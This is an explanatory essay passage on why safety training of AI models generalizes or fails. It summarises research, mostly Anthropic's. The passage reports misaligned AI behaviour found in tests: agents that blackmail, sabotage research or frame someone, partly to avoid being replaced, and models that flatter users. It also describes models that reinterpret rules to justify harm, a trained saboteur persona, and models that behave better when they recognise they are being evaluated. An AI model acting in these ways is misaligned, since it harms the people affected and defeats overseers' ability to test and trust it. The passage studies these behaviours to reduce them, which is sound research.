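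One hypothesis is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model reverts to what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this hypothesis.

Other research also finds that a model's behavior in chat does not fully predict what it does with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote a refusal and took the prohibited action anyway. However, *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which the effects of agents' safety training persisted after later training to make them more helpful.

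Anthropic's researchers first tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. They later had more success with ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misconduct in the tests |
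|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 test-like situations in which the AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Test-like situations in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice chats reached that result with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like situations, and they also led to better conduct in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

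Claude's conduct in the tests also improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the training chats, even though Claude never needed the tools. This fits Stokes and Baer's advice to vary the training.

In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through the next stage of training. These are Anthropic's results for its own models, mostly from tests it designed, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they didn't test.

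### Teaching the reasons

The advice chats may have worked because they taught reasons that apply in many situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The reasons each copy had learned beforehand affected how it generalized from the same conversations.

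The researchers also tried this on agents that discovered they might be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The models then trained on simple conversations without tools. Misconduct in the agent tests fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on conversations that included the model's reasoning, but without the documents, reduced misconduct only to 48 and 14 percent. But with far more of these conversations, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce how much other training a model needs.

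Explanations also made models less likely to reinterpret rules to justify harmful actions. One model trained on bare rules did this with its own safety policies in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 percent.

This resembles what Kelman called internalization, because the conduct appears wherever the underlying values apply. But it isn't evidence that a model holds those values as a person would. Even after training on the constitution, Anthropic's models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently.

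### When traits spread too well

Resocialization programs mostly struggle to get good behavior to spread. Developers also have to worry about bad behavior spreading too easily. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates had a regular relationship:

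Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The number α sets the starting level on the new topic, and the slope β measures how strongly that topic follows the training topic. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, raising the rate of unsafe answers on medical questions from 50 to 84 percent would raise the rate on home repair questions from 31 to 50 percent.

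Models that learned to flatter people on one topic, such as law, flattered about as often on new topics, such as money. Unsafe advice spread less completely. For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted all five models. When one model was left out of the calculation, the line predicted its flattery better than its unsafe answers.

Most changes to the training method reduced the spread of unsafe answers only by making the model learn the trait less well. Training only the last few layers of the model, the final stages of its computation, was an exception. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repair, the slope was 0.37 when training changed the last three layers and 0.63 when it changed the first three. The study covered only questions asking for advice, so the formula may not hold when a model moves from chat to using tools.

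Characters instilled through deliberate training can also last under pressure. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 different personas. They described each persona in about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease." The models learned from a larger model acting out these statements, then trained on their own descriptions of their character and on conversations with themselves. These personas withstood prompts designed to break the role better than personas created with instructions alone or by adjusting the model's internal activity. One of the 11 was a saboteur that hid harmful advice in helpful answers, so the method can make harmful characters last as well as good ones.

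### When a model recognizes a test

A model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test would be like a resident who complies without changing. Models seem able to tell tests from ordinary use, at least to some degree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt using the internal activity of any of six models, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier may partly be detecting differences in wording that don't affect the model's behavior.

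Recognizing a test and acting differently because of it are separate matters, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines each in experiments on 37 open models. The evidence that recognition changes behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point when their outputs seemed to be observed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test.

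A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what models learn about evaluations during training may make them act more safely even when they write nothing about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. In those cases, it had behaved well on the ordinary test partly because it was being tested. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's conduct because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

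Researchers can study this more directly in models than in residents. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

Developers can also make a test look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next response. This avoids most of the cues that a model could use to recognize a test, and shows roughly how often the new model would misbehave in normal use. It is less informative about uses that emerged after those conversations.

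### Which human explanations still apply

The learning account applies best to AI models. A model's trained conduct can depend on cues, as a rat's or a boot camp inmate's can, and varied training helps for a similar reason. The distinction between compliance and internalization is also useful, as long as it refers to when the conduct appears and not to what the model believes.

Explanations based on companions and reputation mostly don't apply to a released model, which has no old friends to return to and no conviction to put off employers. The nearest equivalent is a user who keeps telling the assistant that it is really someone else, much as Saul's old friends would have done. That can change the persona, but the next conversation normally starts afresh. A model also doesn't crave drugs, grow out of crime or forget its training over time. If its conduct changes after release while its weights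 stay the same, the cause must be what people ask of it or the tools and instructions they give it.

Selection is also a much smaller problem than in the prison studies. A developer can give two identical copies of a model conversations that differ in only one cue and repeat the comparison thousands of times, and no copy drops out. But the developer still chooses which situations to test, and any fault the tests miss will be in every copy it releases.
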